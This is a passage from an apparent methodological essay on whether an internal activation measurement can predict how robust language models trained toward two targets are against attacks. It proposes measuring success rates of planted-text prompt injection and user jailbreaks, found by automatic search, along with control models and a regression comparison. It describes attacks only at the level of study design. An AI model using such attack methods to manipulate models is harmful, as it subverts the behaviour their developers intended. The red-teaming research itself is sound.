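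Using the same kind of pair, on prompts held out from training, solves much of the measurement problem. The direction for the intent-following models is the average activation on the A answers minus the average on the B answers, and the direction for the fixed-values models is the reverse. Reversing a direction leaves d′ unchanged, so the same texts can be used to measure both targets, and neither can benefit from a cleaner set of examples. The laboratory would also measure d′ in the base model and record how much it rose during training.

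Activations on a finished answer may reflect the model's recognition of the two kinds of answer more than its choice between them. Labeling prompts by what the model did would reflect its behavior more directly, but a well-trained model rarely fails on ordinary prompts, so there would be few failures to compare.

A successful attack must count as a failure for either model. If a user asks an intent-following model for a balanced speech, answer B is what the user wants, so giving it is not a failure. Text that an outsider plants in a document works better, because neither model should let it change the answer. The laboratory can use the same automatic method to search for planted text against each model, with the same number of queries, and can test user jailbreaks on the fixed-values models separately. It should also test unfamiliar prompts without an attacker, such as requests in an unusual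 dialect.

A model may be harder to push from A to B than from B to A, regardless of how it was trained. To check, the laboratory could train a few control models on the same prompts with A or B chosen at random. If planted text moves these models from A to B on 30 percent of attempts and from B to A on 60 percent, then the intent-following models faced the easier test, and the raw attack success rates would overstate their robustness.

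The analysis would begin within each target. The laboratory would leave out one training method at a time, fit a prediction on the models from the other two, and check whether the measurement improves on a count of failures from 50 attack prompts. If it doesn't do so for both targets, there is no point in comparing them. If it does, the next step is to fit a single equation to all the models:

attack success = a + b·m + c·T + d·m·T

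Here m is the measurement, and T is 1 for intent-following models and 0 for the others. If c and d are both close to zero, with narrow intervals, a given value of m corresponds to about the same attack success for either target. The laboratory needs this result before it can infer from a higher measurement that one target is more robust than the other.

Suppose instead that attacks succeed on 60 − 15m percent of attempts against fixed-values models and 80 − 15m percent against intent-following models, where m is the measurement. Within each target, the measurement predicts the attack success rate perfectly. But attacks succeed 35 percent of the time against an intent-following model with m = 3 and 30 percent of the time against a fixed-values model with m = 2, so the laboratory would choose the less robust model if it chose the one with the higher measurement.

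The laboratory will know a, b, c and d only after it has attacked all 120 models, and by then it can see directly which target withstood the attacks better. The measurement would save work only on later models trained toward the same two targets, and changing the base model would require repeating at least a smaller version of the study.

### From refusal to other targets

There are reasons to expect that a measurement scale calibrated on refusal would fail for intent-following, although calibrating on refusal would be much easier because public models and attacks are plentiful. Refusals are short and often begin with the same words, and whether a model refuses may be determined before it writes anything. In a long answer, a model can follow its user's intent at first and stop following it halfway through. A measurement at the end of the prompt might therefore capture most of what matters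 for refusal but only a small part of what matters for intent-following.

Studies of image classifiers also suggest that a measure can respond to one source of variation but not to others. Most of the measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested tracked the size of the training set but not depth or width. Zhang and Louis found that a measure many researchers regard as one of the most reliable gave nearly identical values for networks trained on three image datasets, although the networks generalized much better on the easiest dataset than on the hardest. Similarly, a refusal measurement that mainly tracked the amount of safety training could rank refusal models well but fail to reflect that one target is harder to instill than another.

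Testing the general claim that targets with higher measurements are more robust would require a sample of targets, with several models trained for each. With only two targets, an unrelated measurement would put them in the right order half the time. With eight, a correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about −0.01 to 0.94, however many models the laboratory trained for each target.
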